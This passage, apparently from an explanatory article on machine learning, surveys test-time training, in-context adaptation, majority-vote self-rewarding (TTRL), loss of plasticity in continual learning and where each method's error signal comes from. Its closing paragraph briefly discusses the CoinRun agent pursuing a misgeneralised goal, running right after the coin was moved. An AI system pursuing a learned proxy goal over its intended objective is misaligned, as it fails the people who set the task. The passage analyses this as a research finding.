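Test-time training trains a network on a task made from the new input before the network makes its prediction. In 2020, Sun and colleagues rotated pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. Because the program sets the angle, it can calculate the network's error without a label for the picture. This helps only if features useful for judging rotation are also useful for the real task. Training on rotated pictures of cows might strengthen features for legs and heads, but a network could also judge rotation by where the ground is.

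Some problems come with solved examples, which are better training material. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues used the few examples in each ARC puzzle to train a language model separately for that puzzle. They hid one example at a time, trained the model to solve it from the others, and added reflected and rotated copies of the examples. Their model, with 8 billion weights, solved 53% of a public set of puzzles, and training on each puzzle raised accuracy by a factor of up to six. On a set of difficult language tasks, the same approach scored 57.8%, compared with 50.5% when the model only read the examples in its prompt.

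Adapting from examples in a prompt takes the least computation, since the model's weights don't change. However, a model may use the examples only to recognise which familiar task it faces. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving the examples random labels hardly lowered the accuracy of many models. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models followed examples with reversed labels, while small models kept to what they had learned earlier. A large model could therefore learn a changed rule from its prompt, but it would learn a wrong rule just as easily.

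A language model can also train on problems without any solved examples. In a 2025 method called TTRL, the model answers each question many times, treats its most common answer as correct and receives a reward for matching it. This more than doubled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics competition. Like entropy minimisation, TTRL strengthens whatever the model already favours, so it probably does harm on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Another 2025 study improved the same model's mathematics considerably with random rewards, so much of TTRL's gain may have come from bringing out skills that the model already had.

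### Continuing to learn

Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard networks can slowly lose the ability to learn, so a network may not keep up with gradual change even if it receives correct answers indefinitely. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object from ImageNet. The network started each task with the weights from the previous one. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model, although the tasks had not become harder.

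The network became worse at learning anything new. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Dohare and colleagues found that many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, that its weights had grown large and that its internal features had become less varied. They found a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep adjusting to changes in ground friction.

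Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a very small proportion of units. It estimates each unit's usefulness from the size of its output and of its outgoing weights, then gives the least useful units new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights are set to zero, so the new units do not affect the network's output until training changes those weights. The method also protects new units for a period, because it would otherwise replace them before training could make them useful. With this method, networks kept learning well throughout the series.

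Later work by Lyle and colleagues, published in 2024, suggests that several separate mechanisms contribute to the loss and that fixing any one of them is not always enough. Combining two ordinary techniques, normalising the features in each layer and penalising large weights, worked well in their tests. Language models may have a related problem. In 2025 Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and the other on 3 trillion. After the same fine-tuning, the version with more training scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks.

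### What supplies the error signal?

Tooby and Cosmides argued that plasticity is useful only with a system to guide it. Each of these methods gets that guidance from a different source.

| Method | Source of the error signal | When the signal misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | The network's own confidence | The network is confidently wrong |
| TTRL | The model's most common answer | The most common answer is wrong |
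| Practice with rotated pictures | An exercise with a known answer | Skill at the exercise does not help with the task |
| Examples in a prompt or puzzle | Whoever wrote the examples | The examples are wrong or share a spurious feature |
| Continued training | Labels or rewards that keep arriving | They arrive late, or reward the wrong thing |

The results support Tooby and Cosmides on the need for guidance. Periodically restoring a network's original weights erases what it has recently learned, yet this beat most methods that let the network adapt freely based on its own confidence. More plasticity did help in the experiments by Dohare and colleagues, but there every task came with correct labels.

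These results do not show that the guidance has to be inborn, since labels come from outside the learner. But labels are scarcest when conditions are new. Doctors facing a new disease have few confirmed diagnoses to train a network on, and the network's confidence is based on the older diseases it learned from.

The source of the signal also determines whether adaptation can correct a wrong goal. If the CoinRun agent kept training with its original reward after the researchers moved the coin, it would miss the reward each time it ran past the coin, and could learn to go for it. If it adapted by becoming more certain of its own choices, it would only run to the right more consistently.
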